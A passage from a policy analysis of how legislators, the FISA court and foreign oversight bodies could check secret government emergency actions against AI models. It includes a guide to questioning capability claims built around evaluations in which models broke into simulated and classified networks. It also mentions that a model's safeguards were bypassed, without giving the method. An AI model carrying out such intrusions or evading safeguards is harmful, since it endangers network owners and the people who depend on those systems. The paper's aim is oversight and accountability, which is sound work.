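The Gang of Eight normally includes four members of each party, but the four from the majority parties have more power because they decide which bills reach the floor and what the intelligence committees investigate. During the two years of unified Republican control described in the Associated Press' *Democrats usher in a new era with their resounding sweep* (2026), all four belonged to President Trump's party, and Just Security called the Republican majorities "unusually deferential". The Democratic leaders could object, tell colleagues or make a speech, but they couldn't pass a funding ban or schedule a hearing on their own.

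Legislators don't always respond to covert action along party lines. Goldwater, a Republican, publicly attacked Reagan's CIA over the harbor mining, and a Republican Senate condemned the mining by 84 to 12. Nedal and Schramm note that Democrats controlled both chambers for much of Eisenhower's presidency and said little about his many covert operations. More recently, an essay republished by the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights found no evidence that the intelligence committees had ever used their powers to stop or seriously change the Syrian arms program. The committees had at least voted on the program, and Representative Adam Schiff had publicly dissented.

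NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress, ushering in a new era* (2026) predicts investigations in both chambers after Democrats take over in January 2027. The new majorities could refuse to refill the CIA's reserve even if Trump objected, but he could veto a ban on a particular operation.

Leaders of either party can do little about an operation that is already finished. Daniel Inouye, the Senate committee's first chairman, insisted in the 1970s on hearing about operations "before irrevocable actions are taken". Suppose the president tells the eight leaders at 6 p.m. that the CIA will erase a criminal gang's copy of a stolen AI model at 8 p.m. They have two hours to call the White House. Congress could not vote before the operation ended, so a vote could affect only the next one.

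An order that slows an American company's model for six months is different, because Congress would have time to hold hearings and pass a funding ban while the order was still in force. But if the order was secret and only eight people knew, they would have to tell their colleagues before Congress could vote on a ban.

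## Judging technical claims in a closed briefing

Before the eight leaders can sensibly object to an emergency action, they have to judge whether the reason for it is true. In an AI emergency, that reason may be one sentence from an intelligence official, such as "this model can break into the power grid". They may be hearing it for the first time, with no notes and no engineer to consult.

Senator Jay Rockefeller, who had become vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee that January, described this problem in July 2003. On July 17 he received his second briefing on President Bush's warrantless surveillance program. Afterwards he consulted the committee's Democratic staff director, without revealing what the briefing had covered, and wrote to Vice President Cheney. *Review of Senator John D. Rockefeller’s Service on the Senate Select Committee* (Adler, Ekberg and colleagues, 2014)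 quotes the letter at length. "I am neither a technician nor an attorney," Rockefeller wrote, adding that because he couldn't consult staff or a lawyer about the program, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". According to the journalist James Risen, administration officials had told him he had to write the letter himself.

Cheney never replied. Rockefeller released the letter in December 2005, days after the press revealed the program. The Washington Times (2005) reported that Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, who had attended the same briefing, was "puzzled" by the letter. The American Spectator's *Roberts Rakes Rockefeller* carried Roberts's rebuttal that Rockefeller had remedies and pursued none of them. The Hill's *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A ‘CYA’* quotes Cheney calling the letter "a bit of a CYA letter", meaning that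 Rockefeller wrote it to protect himself from later blame.

Rockefeller's critics may have been right about his motives, since he kept a sealed copy of his letter to Cheney and didn't ask him to admit a particular lawyer or engineer. But Rockefeller was right that he needed that kind of help. A good lawyer who read the Justice Department's opinion on the program in July could have seen that it ignored a law on wartime surveillance. Only someone who knew how the NSA's collection worked could have seen that the opinion also described the agency's activities falsely.

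Rockefeller did press for more once the program was public. In March 2006 the committee rejected his proposal for a thorough review (Senator Rockefeller's office, *Vice Chairman Rockefeller's Reaction to Senate Intelligence Committee Action Today*, 2006). Instead, a subcommittee of seven senators gained access, as did three staff members later, but the minority's lawyer did not. Since February, Rockefeller had been asking for the presidential orders, the legal opinions and details of what the surveillance had achieved. By September he had received only a fax of administration-approved talking points, according to Adler and colleagues.

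### How the Senate checked the CIA's claims

Rockefeller's letter shows that a legislator can be unable to judge a briefing, but it doesn't show how often briefings are wrong. The best evidence on that question is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's study of the interrogation program that grew out of the September 2001 memorandum.

The CIA had told the White House, the Justice Department and Congress that coercive interrogation had stopped specific plots and led to the capture of specific terrorists. It also said it could not have obtained the information any other way. Committee staff compared 20 of the most prominent examples with the CIA's own records and found that all 20 were wrong in fundamental respects. In some, the success had no connection to anything the detainee said during or after coercive interrogation. In the others, the CIA or another agency already had the information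 from another source, or the detainee had provided it before the coercive interrogation began.

A leader in a briefing could have asked the decisive question without any expertise: "When did you first learn this, and from whom?" Checking the answer would have been hard, because the dates were in CIA cables and reports.

The Justice Department didn't check the CIA's claims either. From 2002 to 2007, its Office of Legal Counsel relied on the CIA's descriptions of how interrogators used the techniques, what the techniques did to people and how well they worked. In its first approval, in August 2002, the office accepted that the interrogation team was certain Abu Zubaydah was hiding information about planned attacks. In 2005 and 2007, it found the techniques legal partly on the grounds that they had produced "otherwise unavailable" intelligence. The department warned that its conclusions might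 not hold if the facts changed, but the CIA rarely told the department when it discovered that it had supplied wrong information. Leaders who hear that government lawyers have approved an action against an AI company should not treat the approval as evidence that the model is dangerous, because the lawyers may have heard the same briefing.

Legislators who asked for more information usually failed to get it. Bob Graham, then chair of the Senate intelligence committee, requested more in 2002. The CIA didn't respond, and officials noted internally that he would leave the committee in January. In 2006 the agency refused to give the full committee documents Rockefeller wanted for an investigation.

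Briefing more people didn't make the briefings accurate. The committee's leaders received false information before September 2006, and the full committee received more of it afterwards. Wider notice still had an effect. In February 2008 both chambers voted to limit the CIA to the interrogation methods in the Army's field manual, but Bush vetoed the bill. Meanwhile, CIA Director Michael Hayden told a group of foreign ambassadors that every committee member was "fully briefed" and that this was "America's program", although several senators had criticized the program in writing.

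In its June 2013 response to the study, the CIA accepted many criticisms of how it had managed the program but denied that it had set out to mislead anyone. It maintained that interrogating these detainees had produced intelligence that helped stop attacks, but took no position on whether other methods would have produced the same intelligence. This was a significant concession because the Justice Department's later opinions had relied on the claim that the intelligence could not be obtained otherwise.

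The committee's Republican minority also defended the program's value and objected that the staff had interviewed no CIA officials. Senator Dianne Feinstein explained in her foreword that a criminal investigation was under way and the CIA would not compel employees to appear. The staff instead used interviews that the CIA's inspector general and historians had already conducted. The objection carries some weight on intent, because officials might have explained why they said what they did. It carries much less on when the CIA learned something, because a dated cable is better evidence than someone's memory years later.

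For the study, a small group of staff reviewed more than six million pages at a building the CIA had leased, and wrote a report of more than 6,700 pages. The committee began the study in March 2009, approved it in December 2012 and published the summary in December 2014, more than twelve years after the first briefing on the techniques. Nobody could complete a study like this during an emergency, and very little of it would have been possible without access to the CIA's records.

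### Mythos and the classified networks

At a congressional hearing on June 11, 2026, Senator Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, said General Joshua Rudd had told him that Mythos, an Anthropic model, needed only hours to break into "almost all of our classified systems". Rudd leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command. Warner was arguing that the government should require tests of advanced models before their release.

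The claim soon changed as people repeated it. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports that *The Economist* quoted Warner accurately, but social media users turned the quotation into an NSA confirmation of a breach. The break-in was reportedly an internal exercise in which NSA testers used Mythos to look for weaknesses in the agency's networks. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the *Economist* article, said the quotation should not be read literally. He thought the result "surely depends on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions", and regretted not adding caveats.

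Joshi's reading is sensible, but it is a guess because the test's conditions are secret. International Business Times' *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* reports that no government agency had publicly confirmed the claim and that nobody had disclosed which systems were involved. Basic facts about the test are also unclear. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* identifies the model as Mythos Preview, an early version, and appears to attribute the exercise to Anthropic, not the NSA.

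Rudd's reported sentence could describe at least three different results. Mythos might have started outside the networks and found its own way in, which would be extraordinary because agencies normally keep classified networks separate from the public internet. The testers might instead have placed it inside, as if a spy had already connected a laptop, and measured how far it could spread. Or experienced hackers might have chosen the targets and used Mythos to write the attack code faster.

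Each result would call for a different response. If Mythos could get in from outside without help, the case for restricting it immediately would be strong. If it needed a connection inside the building, tighter control over who could plug in a device might reduce the risk more than cutting off the model's customers. If it mainly made experts faster, the NSA would have to ask how much slower the same experts would be with another model.

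Warner may know which of these happened but be unable to say so in public. Still, a leader who heard only the sentence Warner repeated would not know enough to approve or oppose an emergency order. The day after the hearing, the Commerce Department sent its export order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Officials defended the order by citing a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which is a different claim and would need its own test.

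### What to ask about a capability claim

A published test shows what a leader should ask. On December 1, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, released results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Unlike the institute's earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted way in.

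An official could give the eight leaders a summary of this that is accurate but leaves out nearly everything they need to know: "In government tests last month, an American AI model broke into a hardened company network every time. It needed as little as five hours and 18 minutes, and about $50."

| Question | Answer for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| What did the model break into? | A simulated office network, smaller than most companies' and with no cloud systems or real users | Results may differ on a real network |
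| Where did it start? | With more internal access than planned, because of a setup error, but without login credentials | Breaking in from outside is a separate step |
| Were its safeguards on? | No | The public version is harder to misuse |
| Was anyone defending the network? | Automated controls, but no security team | The test didn't show whether defenders would catch it |
| How many runs succeeded? | 12 of 12, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 | The five-hour run was the fastest, not the typical one |
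| Who ran the test? | A UK government institute, on a network it built with the security firm SpecterOps | Neither the developer nor an agency seeking an order ran it |

*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) gives the fullest account of these limits, and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports the typical times and costs.

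A test with the safeguards turned off can be fair, depending on the emergency. If the government fears that criminals will misuse the public version through OpenAI's website, the leaders need results with the safeguards on. If thieves have stolen the weights, results with the safeguards off are more relevant, because the thieves control the software and can try to remove its protections. A briefer should therefore be able to explain why the test conditions match the emergency.

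The test had no security team, so it is less informative about the NSA's networks, which people watch around the clock, than about the network of a small hospital, which nobody monitors at night. Thesis9 notes that the result does not show whether the model could avoid detection or do real damage on a live network.

The number of runs matters because a single success could be a fluke. If each run had the same chance of success, a model that succeeded 78 percent of the time would succeed in all 12 runs only about 5 percent of the time. By the same standard, one success in one run is compatible with a success rate as low as 5 percent. But all 12 runs attacked the same network, so they show that the model can reliably beat Zero Energy but not how often it would beat other networks.

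Zero Energy represents a fictional company doing commercial research and, despite its name, has nothing to do with the power grid. To support a claim about the grid, testers would need to show that a model could get past a utility's office computers and reach the systems that control its equipment, which utilities often keep on a separate network. A leader who hears a claim about the grid should ask whether the model reached those control systems or only the office computers.

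The leaders should also ask what a second evaluator found. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra, which had solved Zero Energy in all 11 completed runs, succeeded on 39 percent of Irregular's "Hard" challenges and solved none of its "Elite" ones. The tasks were different, so these results don't contradict the British ones, but a briefer could make the same model sound unstoppable or limited by mentioning only one of the tests. The difficulty labels are also only a rough guide, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the "Hard" challenges (17 percent) than on the "Easy" ones (14 percent).

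Wording can also change the strength of a claim. Before GPT-6.2 Astra's release, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities. That means its tests had not shown the model to be safe, which is a weaker claim than that they had shown it to be dangerous. OpenAI's caution proved justified, because it later rated Astra "Critical," its top rating for cyber risk, and the Zero Energy results support that rating. Being unable to rule out a danger is probably a good enough reason to delay a release for a week, but it is a poor reason to destroy someone's data center.

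A briefing can also understate a danger. Thesis9 reports that the institute called its results "a floor, not a ceiling" and said GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. If officials tell the leaders that a model failed a test and is safe to put back online, the leaders should ask how hard the testers tried.

Finally, they should ask what other models can do. If Anthropic was right that less capable models could find the same flaws as Fable 5, the June export order removed much less danger than it appeared to. Models whose weights anyone can download make the problem worse, because the government can't recall them. In 2025 these models lagged the most advanced ones by 6 to 10 months in the AI Security Institute's internal evaluations, and the institute later found that the gap had narrowed. It cautioned that this didn't predict whether they would match the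 latest jumps in hacking ability. An order against one company may therefore delay the danger by only a few months, and the briefer should say how the government plans to use that time.

### Who could check the answers

The eight leaders could ask all of these questions from a one-page list, without technical training, and even a vague answer would be informative. But asking questions is a much better way to find missing context than to catch false statements. The public knows about the setup error in Zero Energy because the institute disclosed it. If a briefer hadn't known about a similar error, or had chosen not to mention it, a senator who asked whether the test was fair would have heard "yes". The CIA's claims about interrogation were specific, confident and wrong, and people needed access to the records to expose them.

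An AI claim is easier to check than a claim about a foiled terrorist plot because someone can repeat the test. Constantin reports that the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November. At the median cost, 12 runs would come to about $2,000. But the test network took five months to design, build and secure. A trusted evaluator that already had suitable networks and access to the model could check many claims about hacking ability within a week.

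| Who checks | Could they help on the first night? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Committee staff with clearances | Yes, if they can join the briefing | A few people can't cover every technical field |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Unlikely | Restrictions on access to intelligence work |
| A revived Office of Technology Assessment | Unlikely | It wrote long studies, not overnight advice |
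| O'Keefe's Congressional AI Research Office | Possibly, with experts on call | Congress would have to create it |
| Outside evaluators with clearances | They could read test logs, but a new test would take days | They depend on others for access to the model |

Committee staff are the quickest option. Section 3093 allows the president to include them, and Casey told the committees' staff directors about the Stinger missiles. One engineer for each party could read the test report while the official was still in the room. Two more people would then learn a secret that the agency's testers, and often the company's, already know.

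GAO, Congress's audit agency, has many more experts and long experience of checking official claims against records, but a 2011 intelligence directive generally keeps its auditors from reviewing core intelligence operations and analysis. GAO would be more useful afterwards, particularly for reviewing an order from a department like Commerce, which isn't part of the intelligence community.

The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on new technologies until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. A revived office could prepare legislators before a crisis, for instance by publishing a guide to what makes a good cyber test, but it would be little help to a leader who had to respond within hours.

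O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes a Congressional AI Research Office that would be closer to what the eight leaders need. It would have permanent technical experts, staff with clearances, and secure computers for examining classified systems. It could run its own tests, but it would rely heavily on tests run by others and would need to be able to critique them. O'Keefe designed the office to help Congress approve the government's own AI systems in advance, so an emergency role would require experts on call and permission to enter restricted briefings.

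O'Keefe would divide the office into majority and minority staff, with some shared nonpartisan experts. Each leader would then have a trusted adviser, which is valuable when the president's party controls Congress. The two advisers might interpret the same test result along party lines. Even so, Rockefeller's experience in 2006, when the minority's lawyer was left without access, is a good argument for guaranteeing places to both parties.

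O'Keefe also argues that Congress shouldn't depend on executive branch testers such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British institute is a partial counterexample, since it belongs to a government and still published its own mistake, but it wasn't trying to justify an emergency order. The CIA's inspector general is a more worrying precedent. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, CIA personnel gave that office inaccurate information about the interrogation program, and the inspector general repeated some of it in an otherwise critical 2004 review. Any checker, inside or outside the government, needs the original test logs and a working copy of the model, because a summary from the agency could pass on the agency's errors.

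Outside evaluators have the most relevant experience, and the government could give some of them clearances before an emergency. They would still need access to the model. In June, Straight Arrow reports, the export order against Anthropic also cut off access to Mythos for the UK's AI Security Institute, one of the world's leading testers, just as officials were arguing about how dangerous Anthropic's models were. An emergency order should exempt evaluators who could check the reason for it.

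None of these checkers could rerun a test on a model that the United States doesn't have. If officials want to sabotage a foreign lab because they believe its next model will be able to attack the grid, the evidence may be an informant's report, intercepted messages or an estimate of the lab's computing power. A technical adviser could say whether the claim was plausible, given what similar American models can do. The leaders would also need to know how many independent sources the agency had, and whether any of them had seen the model work.

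## Asking a secret court for approval

Congressional leaders who doubt an official's claims about an AI model can object, but a judge could refuse permission. The United States already has a court for secret national security requests, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which Congress created in the 1978 surveillance law, FISA. It hears government applications to wiretap or search suspected spies and terrorists inside the country. In an emergency, officials can act first and apply within a week.

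### How the court works

The chief justice picks the FISC's 11 judges from among sitting federal district judges, each for a single term of up to seven years. Under 50 U.S.C. § 1803, they must come from at least seven judicial circuits, and at least three must live within 20 miles of Washington. One judge normally decides each application. A judge who denies an application must give written reasons. The government can't then take the same application to another judge, but it can appeal to a three-judge court of review.

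To get a wiretap, the government needs the attorney general's approval and must show probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent and is using, or about to use, the phone line or account in question. Foreign governments and international terrorist groups count as foreign powers. An American can't be considered a foreign power or its agent solely because of speech or other activity that the First Amendment protects. The judge also reviews the government's "minimization" rules, which limit what agencies may keep and share about Americans.

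The hearings are one-sided because a suspect who knew about the application would stop using the phone. For the same reason, ordinary judges issue search warrants without hearing from the suspect. But people usually notice when the police search their house, and if prosecutors charge them, their lawyers can challenge the warrant. Most FISA targets never learn about the surveillance, and defendants who learn of it almost never see the application.

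In 2015 Congress gave the court outside advisers, called amici curiae ("friends of the court"). The court must appoint one when an application raises a new or significant question of law, unless it finds an appointment inappropriate. It may also appoint one for technical help. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae* lists a digital forensics specialist and several technology executives alongside the lawyers.

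These advisers have sometimes changed the result. In 2018 they argued that the FBI was breaking the law by not recording which of its database searches were for information about Americans. Judge James Boasberg agreed, and the court of review upheld him on that point in 2019. But the judge in each case chooses which issues the advisers address and decides which documents are relevant to their work, and the government doesn't have to give them privileged information. Since 2024 the court has also had to assign a lawyer to look for weaknesses in any application to wiretap an American.

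### Acting first and applying within seven days

Suppose the FBI learns at 9 p.m. on a Monday that a foreign spy is about to call an accomplice. Under section 1805 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, the attorney general can immediately authorize a wiretap if he or she reasonably concludes that there is no time to get a court order and that the facts would justify one. The attorney general or a deputy must tell a FISC judge when the wiretap is authorized. The full application is due as soon as practicable, and no later than 9 p.m. the following Monday. Without an order, the wiretap must end when the FBI has the information it wanted, when the judge denies the application, or when the seven days run out, whichever comes first.

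If the judge says no, the government can't use what it heard as evidence in any court, agency or congressional proceeding. Officials also can't use or share information about an American without that person's consent, unless it points to a threat of death or serious injury and the attorney general approves. The phone company can't be sued for helping.

Covert action law has no equivalent of the court review required for emergency surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Officials who begin surveillance without a court order must apply for one within seven days. If the judge denies the application, the surveillance must end and officials generally cannot use what they collected. The same seven-day limit applies to physical searches.

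The emergency procedure postpones the judge's decision but does not lower the standard of proof. Officials complained in 2001 that FISA was too slow, partly because the attorney general still needed a case that would satisfy a judge and had only 24 hours to file it. Congress extended the limit to 72 hours that December and to seven days in 2008. The longer limit would help in an AI emergency, where engineers might need several days to write up a test properly, but the attorney general would still need good evidence from the start.

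### Do the judges ever say no?

From 1979 to 2012, the court rejected 11 of nearly 34,000 surveillance applications, and critics concluded that it was a rubber stamp. The latest figures can support or undercut that view, depending on which count is used. In its annual letter to Congress, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reported that the court approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance in 2025 and modified only eight. The letter also gives the court system's own count, in which the court received 257 proposed surveillance and search applications, granted 157 as submitted (61 percent), modified 82 (32 percent), denied 15 in part (6 percent) and denied three outright (1 percent).

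The two counts differ mainly because the government must send the court a draft at least seven days before it wants a decision. Judges and their staff ask questions, and the government may narrow the request or drop it before filing a final version. If the government drops a request at the draft stage, the court system counts it as a denial, but the first count leaves it out.

The court changed or refused about 39 percent of the government's original requests, so "rubber stamp" is an unfair description of how the judges work. High approval rates are also normal for secret applications, since ordinary federal judges approve nearly every criminal wiretap request. Critics can reply that the figures don't show how much the changes mattered, because removing a target and adding a reporting requirement could both count as modifications. Approval rates also can't show whether the approved applications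 were true, and the best evidence on that comes from audits.

### The Carter Page applications

In October 2016 the FBI got an order to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign whom it suspected of working with Russia. The court renewed it three times, and a different judge signed each of the four orders. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications. For example, the FBI hadn't told the court that Page had earlier been an approved contact of another US intelligence agency and had told that agency about some of the Russians he met. An FBI lawyer had altered an email to hide that relationship and later pleaded guilty. The Justice Department conceded that at least the last two applications had lacked probable cause.

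Horowitz's office then audited 29 other applications to see whether the problem was wider. The FBI keeps a file of documents meant to support every factual statement in an application. It couldn't find the file for four of the 29, and the other 25 applications all contained apparent errors or unsupported statements, an average of about 20 each. By 2021 the auditors had counted more than 400 failures to follow the file procedure. The Justice Department told the court that very few of the errors were material, meaning important enough to affect a judge's decision.

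That answer is reassuring about the 29 cases, though it came from the department that had filed the applications. It is less reassuring about the method, because a support file can show that each sentence in an application is accurate but not that important facts were left out. The worst problems in the Page case were facts the FBI had omitted, and the four experienced judges who read the applications could not have known what was missing.

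### Moving a secret program into court

The court has also approved programs far broader than a single wiretap, including much of the surveillance that President George W. Bush had first run without court orders.

The most disputed approval came in May 2006. A law known as Section 215 let the FBI obtain business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. A FISC judge accepted that this covered the records of nearly all Americans' phone calls, because analysts couldn't know in advance which calls would lead to a terrorist. Under that reading, almost any record could count as relevant. More than a dozen judges renewed the order, but the court did not fully explain its legal basis in writing until August 2013, after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had revealed the program. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York, after hearing both sides, ruled that the law had never allowed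 the program. Congress voted to end it the following month.

The NSA also broke the court's rules for the phone records. In 2009 it admitted that it had been checking incoming records daily against a list of almost 18,000 phone numbers. Only about one in nine of those numbers met the court's standard of suspicion. The court learned of this from the government more than two years after the violations began.

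The judges were tougher about listening to calls and reading emails. In January 2007 one judge allowed the NSA to pick its own foreign targets under a general order. When the order came up for renewal that spring, a second judge rejected the legal theory behind it and required the court to approve targets. That slowed the NSA down, so the administration took the issue to Congress, which debated it publicly and passed a temporary law in August 2007 and Section 702 of FISA in 2008.

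### Section 702 and the 2026 debate

Section 702 lets the NSA collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. The FISC reviews the program's rules once a year but doesn't choose the targets, who numbered almost 350,000 in 2025, according to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*. When Americans talk to those foreigners, their communications end up in the database too, and the FBI can search it for information about those Americans. The court found that the FBI's violations of the search rules were "persistent and widespread". Agents had searched for people arrested at protests and for political donors.

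The number of FBI searches for Americans then fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, as Newsday (2025) reported. It rose by about a third the next year, to 7,413, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). Congress had made 56 changes to the program in 2024, but supporters and critics disagree about how to interpret the numbers, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain*. The count may also become less useful because, as Just Security points out, a language model can find an American's messages by their meaning, without anyone typing the name that would register as a search.

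The FISC rejected the argument that the FBI needs a warrant for these searches, but according to Brookings, a Washington research institute, a 2019 appeals court opinion and a December 2024 trial court ruling supported it. Both came from the same criminal case, in which a defense lawyer could argue against the government.

Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026. Congress had extended it twice for short periods in April, and the Senate declined to take up a three-year renewal that the House had passed (The Washington Times, 2026). Democratic support then collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official, to oversee the intelligence agencies (CBS News, *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring*, 2026).

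Collection continues because the court approved a year of it in March. The approval lasts until March 17, 2027, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, want to renew the law before the new Congress arrives in January. Senator Ron Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms, and privacy groups want a warrant requirement. In Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026), 27 organizations asked congressional leaders not to attach a renewal to the annual defense bill.

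Unless Congress acts, starting in March the government will generally need a separate order for each target, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The lapse removed only one part of FISA, leaving the court, its ordinary wiretap and search powers, and the seven-day emergency procedure in place.

### What the court could approve against an AI system

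The FISC could approve very little of what a secret AI emergency action might involve. The most relevant power the U.S. Code gives it is to authorize physical searches, inside the United States, of property belonging to a foreign power or its agent, in order to collect foreign intelligence.

| Action | Could the FISC approve it today? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copy stolen weights from a server in Virginia that a foreign spy agency uses | Probably | This is a search of a foreign power's property |
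| Do the same to a criminal gang's server | Doubtful | An ordinary gang isn't a foreign power |
| Copy an American company's own model to study it | No | The company isn't a foreign power or its agent |
| Take the company's weights into custody to protect them | No | Same reason, and the purpose isn't to collect intelligence |
| Shut down or slow an American model | No | This is neither surveillance nor a search |
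| Sabotage a data center abroad | No | The search power stops at the border |

In the fourth case, the court could let agents search the office and laptop of an employee they had good reason to think was a foreign spy. That might be enough to stop a theft without touching the company's servers.

Congress could widen the court's powers, but the Constitution lets federal judges decide only "cases" and "controversies", which normally means a dispute between parties. Courts have accepted FISA applications because they resemble search warrants, which judges have always issued after hearing one side. Copying a model under a court order is close enough to a search to fit that tradition. Shutting a model down is more like an injunction, and courts normally hear the other party before issuing one or very soon afterwards. Federal courts can issue an emergency restraining order without notice, but it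 usually expires within 14 days, and the other party can ask the judge to lift it sooner. Congress could avoid most of the constitutional problem by making the company a party. That wouldn't work for sabotage abroad, because the target would never appear, and a judge would in effect be advising the president on foreign policy.

### Letting the company argue back

FISA's main reason for excluding the target is much weaker for a shutdown order. The company has to know about the order to obey it, so hearing its lawyers in a closed courtroom reveals little. A hearing could reveal more if the government suspects someone inside the company, but even then the judge could hear from one or two executives whom investigators had cleared.

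Communications companies can already challenge some FISA orders, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) notes. After the temporary 2007 law took effect, Yahoo refused to comply with a surveillance demand. It lost in the FISC in 2008 and again in the court of review. Its lawyers had to argue without seeing some of the government's evidence, and the public didn't learn that Yahoo was the company until 2013. One of those lawyers, Marc Zwillinger, is now on the court's list of amici.

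Yahoo's case shows that a company can fight a secret order, though at some risk. Under Section 702, the court has 30 days to resolve a challenge, and a company that doesn't comply could face a fine of $250,000 a day (Michigan Public (2026)). That would be too slow for a shutdown. The June export controls on Anthropic's models ended after 18 days, so a challenge filed on the first evening could still have been pending. Under FISA's seven-day rule, the government would have had to justify the controls to a judge 11 days before it lifted them.

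The company would also be the judge's best source of facts. In June, Anthropic could have told a court within days that weaker models found the same flaws, and the judge could have ordered the government to produce its test results. The judge would have had a much better chance of catching an omission than the judges in the Page case did. But a company has no reason to volunteer evidence that its model is more dangerous than officials realize, so the judge would also need an independent expert. The technologists on the FISC's current list mostly work in cybersecurity, which suits a claim about hacking but not one about biological weapons.

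Even a well-informed judge needs a legal test to apply. Evidence can establish that someone is an "agent of a foreign power," but whether an AI system is "too dangerous to keep running" is a policy judgment. Without a clearer standard, a judge would probably defer to the officials who said the system was too dangerous.

### When the judge says no too late

FISA's penalty for a rejected emergency wiretap works because the government can keep what it heard from being used. It could do much the same with copied model weights by deleting every copy and barring analysts from using what they had learned. A shutdown that the court later rejects is harder to undo, since customers who left during the week may not return and erased weights may be gone for good. That is a strong reason to allow only steps that engineers can reverse, such as pausing a model, before a judge rules.

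Compensation could make up for some of the damage, but the FISC has no general power to award it. FISA requires the government to pay companies the going rate for helping with a wiretap, but that payment would be trivial compared with the revenue of a major AI model. To recover more, the company would have to bring a separate claim that the government had taken its property, normally in the Court of Federal Claims.

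Whether the government owed compensation would depend on what it did. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Supreme Court ordered compensation for a coal company whose mine the government had seized and run during the Second World War. A year later, in *United States v. Caltex*, the Court denied compensation to oil companies whose facilities in Manila the Army had destroyed to keep them from the Japanese. If officials took over a data center and ran it, the government would probably owe the owner money. If they destroyed a model to keep it from a foreign thief, the government could fairly argue that it owed nothing. This gives officials an incentive to destroy property rather than seize it, which a law setting compensation in advance would remove.

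### A judge's refusal and a legislator's objection

A judge on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court can block a wiretap alone and in secret, whereas a legislator who has learned of a covert action needs a majority to do more than object. The judge also has life tenure, does not answer to a party leader, and must review a written application. Judicial approval is therefore the stronger check on a single, definable act against a company.

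But a judge decides only whether the government has met the legal test, while a senator can also ask whether shutting down the model will hurt the hospitals that use it, or whether a quiet call to the company would work as well. A judge also can't deny approval if the government never requests it. The FISC's presiding judge knew about Bush's surveillance program early on, but the White House wasn't asking for approval, so the judge had no application to deny.

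A court order can also make congressional oversight harder. In 2013 officials defended the phone records program by pointing to all the judges who had approved it, and few legislators could answer because the judges' reasoning was secret. If the congressional leaders received the application along with the order, they could at least check what officials had told the judge.

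## How the United Kingdom, Germany and Canada check secret executive action

Britain, Germany and Canada require someone independent to approve most electronic spying before it starts, much as the United States does with its secret court. Sabotage gets less scrutiny. A British or Canadian minister usually needs a judge or former judge to agree before secretly reading the files in a foreign data center, but may not need that agreement to disable the data center.

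| Question | United Kingdom | Germany | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorizes secret operations abroad? | A secretary of state | For surveillance, the head of the foreign intelligence service | The defense minister, with the foreign minister's consent for active cyber operations |
| Who must approve beforehand? | A judicial commissioner for most spying; nobody for section 7 acts | The Independent Control Council or the G10 Commission for surveillance | The Intelligence Commissioner for spying; nobody else for cyber operations |
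| Who reviews afterwards? | A parliamentary committee and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner | The Parliamentary Oversight Panel | An expert agency and a committee of parliamentarians |
| What can the reviewers demand? | Most records, but ministers can refuse the committee | Files, interviews and site visits, with exceptions | The agency can see everything except cabinet secrets; the committee can see less |
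| Who can block an operation? | The judicial commissioner, for spying | The council or commission, for surveillance | The Intelligence Commissioner, for spying |

### Britain's double lock and its exception

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a British spying warrant needs two approvals, known as the "double lock". A secretary of state decides to issue the warrant, and a judicial commissioner, a current or former senior judge, reviews whether it is necessary and proportionate. In an emergency, the secretary of state can issue the warrant before this review, and the commissioner has until the end of the third working day after it was issued to decide whether to approve it. If the commissioner refuses approval, the spying must stop, and the commissioner can order officials to destroy what they collected.

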